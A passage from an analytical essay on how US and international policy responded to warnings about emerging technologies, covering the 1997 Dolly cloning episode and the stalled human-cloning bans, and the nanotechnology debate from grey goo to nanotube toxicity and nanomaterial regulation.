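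The warnings led to committees and reviews fairly easily but were much less effective at stopping research that scientists wanted to do. The 2012 reviews allowed flu experiments to continue, and the government halted the experiments only after the accidents. The ban on mirror life had no experiments to stop. NIH's 1976 guidelines, which let most experiments resume, also fit this pattern. This reading is plausible but tentative because there are so few cases, and the US clause on embryo trials counts against it.

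Most of the American rules come from funding agencies, which have no power over privately funded work, as He's case showed. The companies now interested in embryo editing do not need federal grants, so only legislation can bind them. Many European countries had such laws before CRISPR existed, so passing one does not always take a scandal, but China passed its criminal penalty after one.

Mirror life offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because scientists warned of the same danger in 1992, with no result, and again in 2024, which led to a funding ban. The harm was still hypothetical in 2024, since nobody had built a mirror organism. But by then the technology was closer, the signatories had given up their own projects, and they had a long technical report and paid staff to promote it. The two warnings differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most. Failed warnings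 also leave few records, and there are probably others like the one from 1992 that nobody has had a reason to look up.

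## A sudden event: Dolly the sheep and human cloning

On February 23, 1997, the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that scientists near Edinburgh had cloned a sheep from an adult animal's cell. The next day President Clinton asked for advice on preventing abuse of the technique, and within two weeks a congressman had introduced a bill against human cloning. James Watson had raised the prospect of cloned people in a national magazine in 1971, but American officials had done little about it for a quarter of a century. At least for its first few months, this episode fits the event explanation better than any other in the history of the four technologies.

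### A copy of an adult

Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute used somatic cell nuclear transfer to clone a sheep. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm. The team removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an udder cell from an adult ewe. The egg began to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it, and they placed the embryo in a surrogate mother. They needed 277 attempts to get one lamb, Dolly, who was born on July 5, 1996.

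Before Dolly, researchers had transferred nuclei from embryonic and fetal cells for over 40 years. Adult cells have already specialised, and many biologists had doubted that an egg could reset their nuclei. Dolly proved that it could, so someone might one day clone a living adult human. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) describes a child cloned this way as a "delayed" genetic twin.

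Dolly harmed no one but meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The news was sudden, because the Roslin team had kept the birth quiet for seven months, and no one had cloned an adult mammal before. It also raised the prospect of a future harm, human cloning, which 89% of Americans called morally unacceptable in a CNN/Time poll reported by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative journalism organisation. Officials and the public learned of Dolly at the same time, and Clinton's letter of February 24 refers to what "was reported today".

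Dolly least clearly meets Birkland's requirement that the harm fall on a definable area or community. After an oil spill, fishermen can testify about what they lost, but the people most at risk from cloning were children who had not been conceived. Many critics also worried as much about family life and society as about those children.

### Fifteen weeks in 1997

Clinton sent his request to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of scientists, doctors, lawyers and ethicists that he had created in 1995, and gave it 90 days to report. On March 4 he barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off. The Commission reported on June 9, fifteen weeks after the request. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA had taken nearly two years.

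Officials could move this fast partly because the Commission and most of the funding ban already existed. Johnson (2003), in *Human Cloning*, a briefing for Congress, explains that a clause in the health department's budget had barred the department since January 1996 from paying to create human embryos for research. The clause covered cloned embryos, and Clinton's order extended the restriction to the other agencies. Neither measure applied to private money.

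An experiment in 1993 came closer to human cloning than Dolly did. Jerry Hall and Robert Stillman of George Washington University separated the cells of very early human embryos and got some of them to grow as separate embryos, which is roughly how identical twins form. The embryos had an abnormality that ruled out a birth. The news made headlines, but it brought no presidential inquiry or national ban. A year later an NIH panel on embryo research advised against funding the transfer of such embryos to a uterus "into the foreseeable future". Johnson traces that panel to a 1993 law that had reopened the question of funding embryo research, so it would probably have met without the experiment. Relias Media's undated article *Twinning/cloning laws are more regulated elsewhere*, apparently written before Dolly, counts no state that banned cloning or twinning.

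The Commission observed that other ways of genetically copying a person would raise many of the same ethical concerns. The different reactions therefore had less to do with ethics than with what people could picture. Embryo splitting copies an embryo whose future nobody knows, and people are used to twins. Dolly was a live animal with a name and a face, and she suggested that a particular adult could be copied. Kingdon's loose category of focusing events, which includes symbols that catch on, explains this difference better than Birkland's stricter list.

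### Why the Commission relied on safety

The Commission concluded that any attempt to create a child by nuclear transfer would be "unacceptably dangerous to the fetus and, therefore, morally unacceptable". It recommended that Congress forbid such attempts in public and private settings for three to five years and then review the ban. It also recommended that the law not restrict the cloning of animals, human cell lines or DNA sequences, because these raised none of the same issues.

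Members of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission had discussed much more than safety. They heard from Jewish, Catholic, Protestant and Muslim thinkers and considered whether a cloned child might feel less of an individual, whether parents would treat the child as an object, and whether cloning would encourage eugenics. They told Clinton they could not agree on all of these questions. In their closing chapter, *Recommendations of the Commission*, they called the psychological harms "more speculative" and wrote that a limit on a private reproductive choice needs a clear social benefit to justify it. Protecting the child from physical danger met that standard, whatever a person's religion or philosophy.

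Critics thought this avoided the moral question. Leon Kass, a bioethicist who had contributed to the Commission's inquiry, argued in a magazine essay that June that cloning a child would be wrong even if it were safe, and that people should take their repugnance at the idea seriously as a moral judgement. If he was right, the Commission had missed the main objection to cloning. A safety argument also weakens as more healthy animals are cloned. The Commission accepted this when it asked for a ban that would expire, and it left open whether the country should ever allow cloning.

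In 2001 President Bush chose Kass to chair a new President's Council on Bioethics, which took up cloning first. Johnson reports that every member opposed cloning to produce children, but that they could not agree on whether to object on grounds of safety alone or on which moral objection mattered most. Their disagreement supports the Commission's judgement that safety was the only reason its members could all accept. The council's example also shows that people can agree on a ban without agreeing on the reason for it, so the Commission may not have needed to rely so heavily on safety.

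The Commission also declined to reopen the ethics of embryo research, which other bodies had recently considered. Asilomar's organisers had narrowed their question in a similar way, and that limit held because a single agency, NIH, wrote the rules. Any member of Congress could bring embryo research back into the cloning debate, so the Commission's limit did not hold.

### Richard Seed and the Senate vote

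Interest was fading by the end of 1997. Around that time, Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced that he would clone babies for childless couples. He offered no evidence that he could do it. Johnson dates the announcement to January 7, 1998. Kaeser's *Nationwide Human Cloning Ban Stymied as Impact Beyond Stated Goal Is Debated*, an article for the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, places it in December 1997, though international coverage began in January.

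Clinton still called for a national ban on human cloning in his State of the Union address, and Kaeser counts 40 bills against it in 22 states between January and March 1998. But only Michigan and Rhode Island enacted bans that year, according to a table by Sonfield (2002), also for Guttmacher. California had acted in 1997, before Seed spoke. Many state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so some of the bills would probably have appeared without him.

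*Cloning sensations* (Horst, 2005) describes how the Danish press treated Seed as a villain against whom society had to mobilise, even though journalists doubted that he could carry out his plan. Within days it emerged that a European declaration against cloning had already been prepared. Seed made the declaration newsworthy but cannot have caused it.

On February 2, the Democratic US senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy introduced a bill that would have made it illegal for ten years to place a cloned embryo in a woman's uterus, but would have let researchers create cloned embryos for other purposes. The next day, the Republican senators Christopher Bond and Bill Frist introduced a rival bill that would have permanently banned using nuclear transfer to create human embryos for any purpose. Both bills would have outlawed the birth of a cloned baby.

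Trent Lott, the Republican leader, rushed the Bond-Frist bill to the floor, and Feinstein used a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to overcome. On February 11 the Senate voted 42–54 against taking up the bill, with 12 Republicans among the opponents. The Feinstein-Kennedy bill died in committee without a vote. The Center for Public Integrity quotes Richard Doerflinger, who lobbied for the Bond-Frist bill for the Catholic bishops, calling the vote "ill-advised". A campaigner who was drafting his own cloning bill blamed the defeat on the Bond-Frist bill's poor wording.

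### How the embryo dispute blocked a ban

The two sides disagreed about the moral status of an embryo in its first days. Many scientists hoped to take stem cells from cloned embryos because the cells would match the patient who supplied the nucleus, making immune rejection less likely. Harvesting the cells destroys the embryo. The National Right to Life Committee, the main American anti-abortion group, therefore considered the Feinstein-Kennedy bill worse than useless, because it would have let researchers create embryos as long as none were born. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, which argues against all cloning, reports that opponents called such bills "clone-and-kill" laws.

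Supporters of abortion rights read the Bond-Frist bill as an indirect attack on abortion, because a statute that treated a newly created embryo as a human being could serve as a precedent. Kaeser thought it might also threaten research on contraceptives that act after fertilisation. Most of the bill's opponents in the Senate avoided this argument and talked about cures for cancer, diabetes and cystic fibrosis, which helped them win over some conservatives.

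Supporters of a total ban also argued that a partial one would be impossible to enforce, presumably because nobody could watch every laboratory that held cloned embryos to make sure no embryo was implanted. Their opponents answered that a total ban would punish scientists who had no interest in making babies.

The House of Representatives voted on both approaches over the following decade, and its votes show the deadlock better than the Senate's single vote.

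| Date | Chamber | Proposal | What it would have banned | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Senate | Bond-Frist | All human cloning by nuclear transfer | 42–54; not taken up |
| July 2001 | House | Weldon | All human cloning by nuclear transfer | 265–162; passed |
| February 2003 | House | Greenwood amendment | Cloning to start a pregnancy | 174–231; failed |
| February 2003 | House | Weldon, reintroduced | All human cloning by nuclear transfer | 241–155; passed |
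| 2007 | House | DeGette | Cloning to start a pregnancy | 204–213; failed |

Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, proposed up to ten years in prison and a civil penalty of at least $1 million for human cloning. His 2003 bill also covered imports, so Americans could not have received treatments that foreign laboratories made from cloned embryos. President Bush endorsed both versions of the bill, but the Senate never voted on either one or on Sam Brownback's companion bills.

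In 2003 and 2007 the House voted down a ban on cloning babies, which nearly everyone said they opposed. Members who regarded embryos as human beings preferred no law to one that protected research cloning. Supporters of research preferred no law to the Weldon bill, which would have banned research cloning too. Since no one had cloned a baby, both sides saw little harm in doing nothing. The recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s had stalled similarly, over whether federal law should override local rules.

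Some votes crossed party lines. Weldon's first bill, the U.S. Congress' *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001), had two Democrats among its four named sponsors, and 63 Democrats voted for it. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator, repeatedly proposed the narrower ban. Former President Gerald Ford wrote to Bush in 2002 to oppose the Weldon approach and recalled that his own administration had handled recombinant DNA with "careful thought" and safety rules.

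The Center for Public Integrity puts more weight on lobbying. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade association, opposed cloning babies but also opposed legislation against it. Between July 1997 and December 1998, it spent more than $1.6 million on lobbying across all its issues, and cloning was one of the main ones. A former aide to Bond said that the industry repeatedly refused to suggest wording it could accept. Lobbying probably helped to defeat the Bond-Frist bill, but it cannot explain why the House twice rejected a narrow ban that the industry would have found easier to live with, or twice passed the total ban that the industry disliked.

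DeLeo and colleagues note that on highly divisive subjects, more attention often leads each side to flood the debate with its own version of the problem. Dolly and Seed put cloning on the agenda, but they also drew in the groups on both sides of the abortion dispute, which monitored every vote.

### Clonaid and other claims

By early 2001 scientists had cloned calves and three generations of mice, but the Center for Public Integrity observed that reports of these clones caused nothing like the stir over Dolly. In November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, announced the first cloned human embryos. It had put new nuclei into 19 eggs, and the most successful embryo stopped growing at six cells. Johnson reports that the announcement rekindled the debate in Congress, and by the end of January 2002 legislators in 15 states had introduced cloning bills.

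On December 27, 2002, Brigitte Boisselier of the company Clonaid announced that a cloned girl, nicknamed Eve, had been born the day before at a secret location abroad. The leader of the Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, had founded Clonaid in 1997. A week later the company claimed a second birth, to a Dutch couple. It never produced a genetic test, saying the parents feared losing custody.

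The House passed Weldon's bill for the second time two months after Clonaid's announcement, but there is only weak evidence that the announcement prompted the vote. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, and a new one had just begun, so Weldon would have had to reintroduce his bill in early 2003 anyway. The announcement also seems to have changed few minds, since 61% of voting members supported the bill, compared with 62% in 2001.

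Seed and Clonaid drew attention although neither showed that they could clone anyone, so a focusing event seems to need only brief credibility to gain attention. He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, by contrast, were real, and China changed its criminal law afterwards. A proven cloned birth might have forced the US Senate to choose between the two bans, much as the Exxon Valdez forced Congress to settle its dispute over oil spills.

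### How the press described cloning

Studies of the news coverage reach seemingly conflicting conclusions. *How Popular Media Represent Cloning as an Ethical Problem*, an article in the Hastings Center's bioethics journal, finds three linked worries in the coverage: the loss of human uniqueness, the sick motives of anyone who would make a clone, and scientists out of control. It argues that most Americans learned about the ethics of cloning before they knew what cloning was.

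In *News Coverage of Genetic Cloning*, Hyde (2006) examined all 230 items that mentioned genetic cloning in three newspapers and on three news websites between 1996 and 1999. More than half focused on techniques and tools. Journalists relied on research institutes and biotechnology companies as sources and emphasized possible future benefits.

Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues counted words in the *Washington Post* and the London *Times* from 1990 to 2001 for *Mass media framing of biotechnology news* (2007). In stories on human cloning, words for benefits outnumbered words for dreaded risks by more than three to one in both papers. Dolly drew more negative coverage in the *Post* than in the *Times*, which they link to the fiercer American debate. Their list of dreaded risks included phrases such as "armies of clones" and references to Hitler, so their count might have mostly missed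 the concerns in a sober article about family life or human dignity. They also list a US ban on human cloning in June 1997, but the Commission had only recommended one.

The findings fit together if journalists treated cloning as two subjects, with cloned babies as a moral horror and cloned cells as a source of cures. The Feinstein-Kennedy bill made the same distinction, and the Bond-Frist bill rejected it.

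The abortion dispute also shaped the language of the cloning debate. *Abortion Rhetoric in American News Coverage of the Human Cloning Debate* (Jensen and Weasel, 2007) compared 167 articles published in mainstream, popular science and evangelical Christian publications between 1997 and January 2003. Three coders marked each article for references to death, the use of "babies" for embryos, appeals to Christian values and promises of cures. Jensen and Weasel found that abortion rhetoric played an important role, with statistically significant differences between the types of publication.

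Evangelical publications supply a third of the articles in the sample, far more than their share of what Americans read. Jensen and Weasel also chose to count abortion rhetoric after noticing it in a first reading. For both reasons, the study is better evidence of how the rhetoric worked than of how much it dominated. As a possible reason the rhetoric persisted, they mention that the Supreme Court settled abortion law in the United States in 1973, while most Western countries settled it through legislation. Some scholars think this left American legislators with an argument they had never finished. The Court overturned its 1973 ruling in 2022.

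All of these studies describe what journalists published, so they cannot show that the coverage influenced officials. Priest, in *Cloning* (2001), a study of leading American newspapers, doubts that the uproar had much lasting effect on opinion or policy. She thinks its main result was that public debate about biotechnology began to include ethics explicitly.

### Bans in the states and abroad

Sonfield lists five state bans by February 2002, although the Center for Public Integrity had counted ten a year earlier, perhaps because it included laws on embryo research that might also apply to cloning. By 2015 there were 17, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*. Seven states, including Michigan and Virginia, banned all human cloning, and ten, including California and Massachusetts, banned only cloning to produce children. Legislators in a single state often have similar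 views on embryos, so they could pass the version they preferred, whereas Congress has to satisfy supporters of both versions.

Germany made it a crime to clone a human embryo in 1990, before Dolly. According to The New Atlantis, more than thirty countries had banned all forms of human cloning by 2005. In contrast, Britain in 2001 became the first country to explicitly permit cloned embryos for research, under regulation. Late that year, a court ruling exposed a gap in the older law, and within weeks Parliament banned the transfer of a cloned embryo to a woman. Strong feelings about embryos therefore did not prevent legislation where one side had a majority that could act. In the United States, however, the Senate's 60-vote rule let either side block a bill.

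The United Nations reached the same deadlock as the United States. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty. The committee's title, as given in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002), shows that the original aim was only to stop cloned births. Governments then argued for years over whether the treaty should also ban cloning for research. The Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reports that countries in favour of a total ban always had more votes, but never enough for a binding treaty.

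They settled for a declaration, which a UN committee approved by 71 votes to 35 in February 2005. The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) on March 8 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asks governments to outlaw all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that saw no such conflict in research cloning could read this wording as allowing it. Britain's ambassador called the result "a weak, nonbinding political statement" and said it would not affect British support for stem cell research, according to an account carried by Fox News (2015).

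### Federal law today

The United States still appears to have no federal statute prohibiting human cloning. The New Atlantis found none in 2015. In 2013, the year researchers in Oregon first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, Representative Andy Harris introduced another bill to ban all human cloning, but it did not pass. Harris later co-sponsored the U.S. Congress' *Human-Animal Chimera Prohibition Act of 2025* (2025), which deals with mixtures of human and animal cells.

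Federal restraint on human cloning comes from funding limits and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a 1998 letter, the FDA announced that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, and that it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The New Atlantis writes that nothing came of the letter, but Johnson reports that the agency investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia in April 2001 and that the laboratory closed soon afterwards. BIO argued that Congress didn't need to legislate because the FDA already had authority over cloning. Some legal scholars doubt that it does, since its claim depends on treating a cloned embryo as a drug.

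More than half the states had no cloning law in 2015. A New York bill to ban human cloning was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A05987* (2025). In a state with no ban, the main legal obstacle for a privately funded clinic that tried to clone a child would be the FDA's untested claim of authority over human cloning.

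## Competing definitions of a risk: nanotechnology

Unlike the two sides in the cloning dispute, people debating nanotechnology often disagreed about what the technology was. To the American engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the word, nanotechnology meant machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. To most laboratory scientists, it meant new materials, such as carbon tubes a few nanometres wide, and better versions of existing products. By about 2005, governments had set aside the danger of self-copying machines, which came from Drexler's definition, and taken up the danger of toxic particles, which came from the scientists' definition.

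### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", devices that would build structures by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Assemblers that could copy themselves would double in number with each generation. Drexler expected enormous benefits, including pollution-free manufacturing and much longer lives, but he also called replicating assemblers and thinking machines "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". In the scenario known as grey goo, replicators would feed on living matter and spread faster than anyone could destroy them.

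In *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, Ball dates wide public awareness of grey goo to 2000. That year Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that people should consider giving up some technologies, possibly including nanotechnology. Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002.

Neither Joy nor Drexler gave officials a practical task. Joy asked whole fields of research to stop. Drexler thought the technology was inevitable and wanted the United States and its allies to develop it first. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, came closest to the Asilomar approach. In 2000 it issued voluntary guidelines against building machines that could replicate in the natural environment. But no agency was paying anyone to build assemblers, so none could enforce the guidelines through grants, the way NIH had enforced its rules on gene splicing.

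### Could assemblers work?

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for his part in discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had drawn him into the field. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms themselves, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and they would also be too sticky to release the atoms they picked up.

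Drexler challenged this in an open letter in 2003, and the chemists' magazine C&EN printed their exchange that December as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that his designs had never included such fingers. He argued that an assembler would position whole molecules, as enzymes do, and that the atoms inside each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate handling.

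Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he thought the comparison weakened Drexler's case. Known enzymes work in water and cannot make anything unstable in it, which rules out steel, silicon crystals and most other materials of modern industry. He argued that the assembler would either share the limits of living things or need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

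Drexler chose the second option and described a "nanofactory", a desktop machine in which conveyors and computer-controlled arms would bring molecules together without a solvent. The machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were precisely positioned. Other chemical groups near the reaction site could do some of what water does around an enzyme. Smalley replied that molecules pushed together will usually react, but seldom in the way the chemist wants. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list".

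Drexler and Smalley's central disagreement was whether controlling the position of molecules is enough to select one reaction out of many. Drexler relied on theoretical calculations, and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how reactions go wrong. Neither could point to a working system or an experiment that ruled one out. Drexler was making the larger claim, so Smalley could fairly ask him for a detailed method. But Smalley went too far when he treated the lack of one as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him.

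By the end, the exchange had turned to politics. Smalley had read 30 essays by Houston-area schoolchildren and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating robots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Drexler accused him of trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility because he feared for research funding. Baum confirms that Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support, though this does not make Smalley's chemistry wrong.

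### The study that Congress changed

Scientists and companies had a lot to lose by then. The Clinton administration had started the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies, and annual federal spending on nanotechnology research grew from $270 million in 2000 to $960 million in 2004. Almost all the money went to materials, electronics and medicine. Researchers who had nothing to do with assemblers risked sharing the blame for them.

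In 2003 Congress was writing a law to fund nanotechnology over a longer term. One version of the bill ordered a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's newer name for his idea, was technically sound. Late in the process, legislators changed the study's subject to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. Chemists could already do this, so the answer was obvious. The New Atlantis reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The Alliance's president mocked the idea of a "devious cabal".

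The New Atlantis called on Congress to restore the study, and argued that legislators were voting for funding because of Drexler's vision. On the House floor, one congressman looked forward to "an age of self-replication". Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, found a similar inconsistency among enthusiasts, who called nanotechnology revolutionary in some arguments and familiar in others. A supporter could call it revolutionary when asking for funding and familiar when answering questions about risk.

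The National Academies still considered Drexler's calculations, as well as self-assembly, in *A Matter of Size* (2006), their review of the federal programme. They concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would achieve, and favoured funding researchers who could back up their models with experiments. They therefore endorsed neither Smalley's claim of impossibility nor a dedicated programme.

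By then Drexler himself was playing down grey goo. According to the Foresight Institute's *New beginnings in nanotechnology policy*, he wanted to draw attention to more serious dangers of molecular manufacturing. His nanofactories contained no free-roaming replicators, so his own design no longer implied the risk of an accident like the one in *Prey*.

Mirror life, like assemblers, would copy itself and has never been built. Biologists who had hoped to make it warned about its dangers, and a US funding ban followed. The warning about assemblers came from people whom many leading chemists regarded as outsiders. The evidence also differed, because ordinary bacteria show that something like a mirror bacterium could reproduce, while nothing like a dry, self-copying machine exists. Lobbying better explains why Congress changed the wording of the study than why no agency took up the risk from assemblers.

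### From grey goo to particles

The ETC Group, a small campaign organisation based in Canada, at first warned of particle contamination and grey goo together. Its January 2003 report listed both among the hazards of nanotechnology and asked for a moratorium on the commercial use of new nanomaterials. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) suggests that the report may have prompted Prince Charles to call for precaution that spring. Newspapers responded with more stories about grey goo.

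The concern about particles does not depend on anyone building a new kind of machine. A gram of very small particles has far more surface area than a gram of large ones, so it can react more readily with living tissue. Some particles are also small enough to enter cells or pass from the lungs into the blood. A substance that is harmless as an ordinary powder, such as the titanium dioxide in white paint, might therefore behave differently at the nanoscale. Toxicologists could test this on animals, and regulators already had rules for dusts and chemicals.

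In *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*, Rip and van Amerom describe how the second concern replaced the first. People who asked for precaution initially worried about grey goo. Rip and van Amerom argue that the balance shifted "irreversibly" in May 2004, when Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, published a report linking the risks of nanotubes to those of asbestos. Insurers had paid out huge sums for asbestos disease, so they had a financial reason to care about a hazard that might appear decades later. Swiss Re's announcement, reproduced by Fondazione Bassetti (2004), cautiously stated that there had been too little research to tell whether nanoparticles posed a threat. Allianz, another large insurer, also called for a precautionary approach.

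Two months after Swiss Re's report, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's leading scientific and engineering academies, published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), which the British government had requested. They found no evidence that self-replicating machines were likely in the foreseeable future, and then considered nanoparticles. They saw no case for a general moratorium but recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new substances, that product labels list them, and that industry avoid releasing them into the environment until researchers knew more.

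Like Asilomar's organisers, the academies left out the wildest fears and proposed measures that existing agencies could carry out, but no body like NIH was ready to impose them. The British government accepted many of the academies' recommendations but declined to set up the dedicated research centre they had requested.

ETC Group saw the change as a partial victory. Its *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) reports that governments on both sides of the Atlantic had "reluctantly conceded" possible gaps in their safety rules, and that the political climate had been very different a year earlier. The new description of the risk clearly came before most of the rules, which fits the framing explanation. But it did not spread on its own, as the evidence about particles was changing at the same time. In March 2004 a toxicologist reported that fullerenes damaged the brains of fish.

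### Speed and caution in one law

President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on December 3, 2003. It authorised $3.7 billion over four years and listed eleven activities for the national programme. Fisher and Mahajan classed seven of them as concerning research, training and facilities, and three as concerning economic competition, including faster movement of discoveries into private companies. The last one requires the programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns as the technology develops.

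Fisher and Mahajan argue that the law calls for both haste and reflection without deciding which should give way. Its tenth activity sets out four ways to consider society's concerns:

- a research programme on those concerns
- work on them inside the nanotechnology research centres
- integration of this work with laboratory research "insofar as possible"
- regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels

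They regard the third as the radical one. Under the first two, ethicists could write reports that no engineer read. If a centre truly combined the two kinds of research, concerns about a material could change how it was designed. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, had warned a House committee in April 2003 against a separate "nano-ethics" programme with no influence on policy.

Congress probably had mixed motives. The House Science Committee rejected an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% of the money for research on ethics and society, which suggests that few members saw such research as central. But the president's science adviser called the provisions "heavy machinery" and a sign of extraordinary interest in Congress. An official at the Commerce Department said the government should address legitimate concerns early "as a business proposition". Officials had seen European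 consumers reject genetically modified food and did not want that to happen again. The government therefore organised research on the concerns without an accident to prompt it, mainly because it expected public opposition.

The Act also lists "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that the programme must consider. Fisher and Mahajan suggest that Congress may have wanted researchers to keep a grave but uncertain possibility in mind or, more cynically, may have included the phrase as an empty concession to popular worries.

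Anderson and Slade (2013), in *Agenda Setting in Emergent R&D Policy Subsystems*, compared documents from Congress, a federal agency and recipients of federal funding, and found that discussion of public values narrowed to more specific concerns after the Act passed. This could be useful, because an agency can act more easily on a question about workers' lungs than on one about the future of humanity. It could also mean that broader questions, such as who would benefit, dropped out. The comparison has no control group, and the Swiss Re and Royal Society reports were also narrowing the discussion, so the Act may not have caused all of the change.

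Under the law, the National Science Foundation funded two centres on nanotechnology and society and later, with the EPA, two on its environmental effects. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, credits the foundation with building a network of independent experts that would otherwise hardly exist. By the time he wrote, federal funding for this work on ethics and society had largely ended.

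### Nanotubes and asbestos

Carbon nanotubes, which are very strong, very thin rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, became the main test of whether governments would act on a specific warning. The warning was based on a comparison with asbestos, whose fibres are dangerous largely because of their shape. Immune cells can engulf and remove short fibres, but long, stiff and durable ones stay in the body, where they can cause inflammation and eventually cancer.

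In *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, Rejeski traces the warning to a 1992 letter in *Nature* from Gerald Coles, a specialist in workplace health. In 1998 *Science* ran an article titled "Nanotubes: The Next Asbestos?" Several scientists played down the danger, including Smalley, who was working on nanotubes and feared the young field would lose support.

In 2008 Poland, Duffin and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Nanotechnology* comparing different kinds of nanotubes with long and short asbestos fibres. They injected the materials into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles the one around the lungs. Within a week, long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scar-like lesions, much as long asbestos did. Short or tangled nanotubes did not.

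Rejeski summarises the 2008 study and a later one as evidence of asbestos-like damage "in the lung", which overstates the 2008 result because the mice did not breathe in the nanotubes. The experiment was also too short to find out whether the mice would develop cancer. It did show that shape matters, which makes a rule necessary for some nanotubes but not for all.

In October 2008 the EPA announced that carbon nanotubes were not necessarily the same chemical as graphite, another form of carbon. Manufacturers would therefore have to submit them for review before production, and the EPA said it would enforce this from March 2009. Rejeski counts more than 15 years between the first warning and this step.

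### Voluntary reports and binding rules

Regulators began by asking companies for information.

| Date | Place | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Berkeley, California | Companies must report the nanoparticles they handle and any known hazards | Binding, in one city |
| 2006–08 | Britain | The government asks companies for data on nanomaterials | Voluntary |
| 2008–09 | United States | The EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program asks companies for data | Voluntary |
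| 2009 | European Union | Companies must notify regulators of nanomaterials in cosmetics and label them | Binding from 2013 |
| 2011 | France | Companies must declare substances "in a nanoparticulate state" | Binding; reporting began in 2013 |
| 2017 | United States | Companies must give the EPA a one-time report on nanoscale chemicals | Binding |
| 2018 | European Union | Chemical companies must supply safety data on nanoscale forms | Binding from 2020 |

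The voluntary schemes gathered little information. Britain received about a dozen submissions in two years. In the United States, 29 companies and organisations had described 123 materials by the end of 2008, and the EPA estimated that it had received no reports on roughly 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. A company that reported a possible hazard gained little and might alarm its customers, which may explain the weak response.

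The main American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, left gaps in the regulation of nanomaterials. Bosso explains that the law exempted about 62,000 chemicals already in use. Many nanomaterials are small versions of those substances, and the EPA decided in 2008 that size alone does not make a chemical new. Companies could also keep safety data confidential by claiming it was business information. The EPA had not tried to use the law to take a substance off the market since 1991, when a court overturned most of its ban on asbestos.

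Democrats in Congress tried to update the law in 2009 and 2010, partly because of nanomaterials, but the effort collapsed after Republicans won the House. Congress passed a reform in 2016 with support from chemical companies and some of their critics. It requires the EPA to review the safety of chemicals in use and narrows confidentiality claims, but it has no separate rules for nanomaterials.

The European Union could act earlier because its 2006 chemicals law, REACH, already made companies responsible for showing that their substances were safe. Bosso lists REACH among the reforms that followed a loss of public confidence, in this case over how governments had managed chemicals. REACH covered nanotechnology even though nanotechnology had caused no such crisis.

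France went furthest, although the government's national public debate on nanotechnology went badly. Activists disrupted the meetings because they saw the debate itself as a way to promote the technology. Laurent (2017), in *Democratic Experiments*, describes a February 2010 session whose participants learned the location only after meeting an organiser at a Paris metro station. Few consumer and environmental groups took part in the debate, and the most concerned members of the public were trying to stop it. France still became the first country to make companies declare nanoparticles. French officials therefore took up the risk without an accident or a successful public discussion.

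Recent European rules tend to deal with particular ingredients. The EU banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring in 2022 because its safety agency could not rule out damage to DNA, and in 2024 it banned a dozen nanoscale ingredients in cosmetics, including forms of gold and platinum. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the separate notification for nanomaterials in cosmetics as part of a plan to simplify chemicals law. Softer measures remain common. *Too Enabling to Fail* (Surber, 2025) describes a system that combines regulation with non-binding codes of conduct and industrial standards.

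### A thousand products and little news

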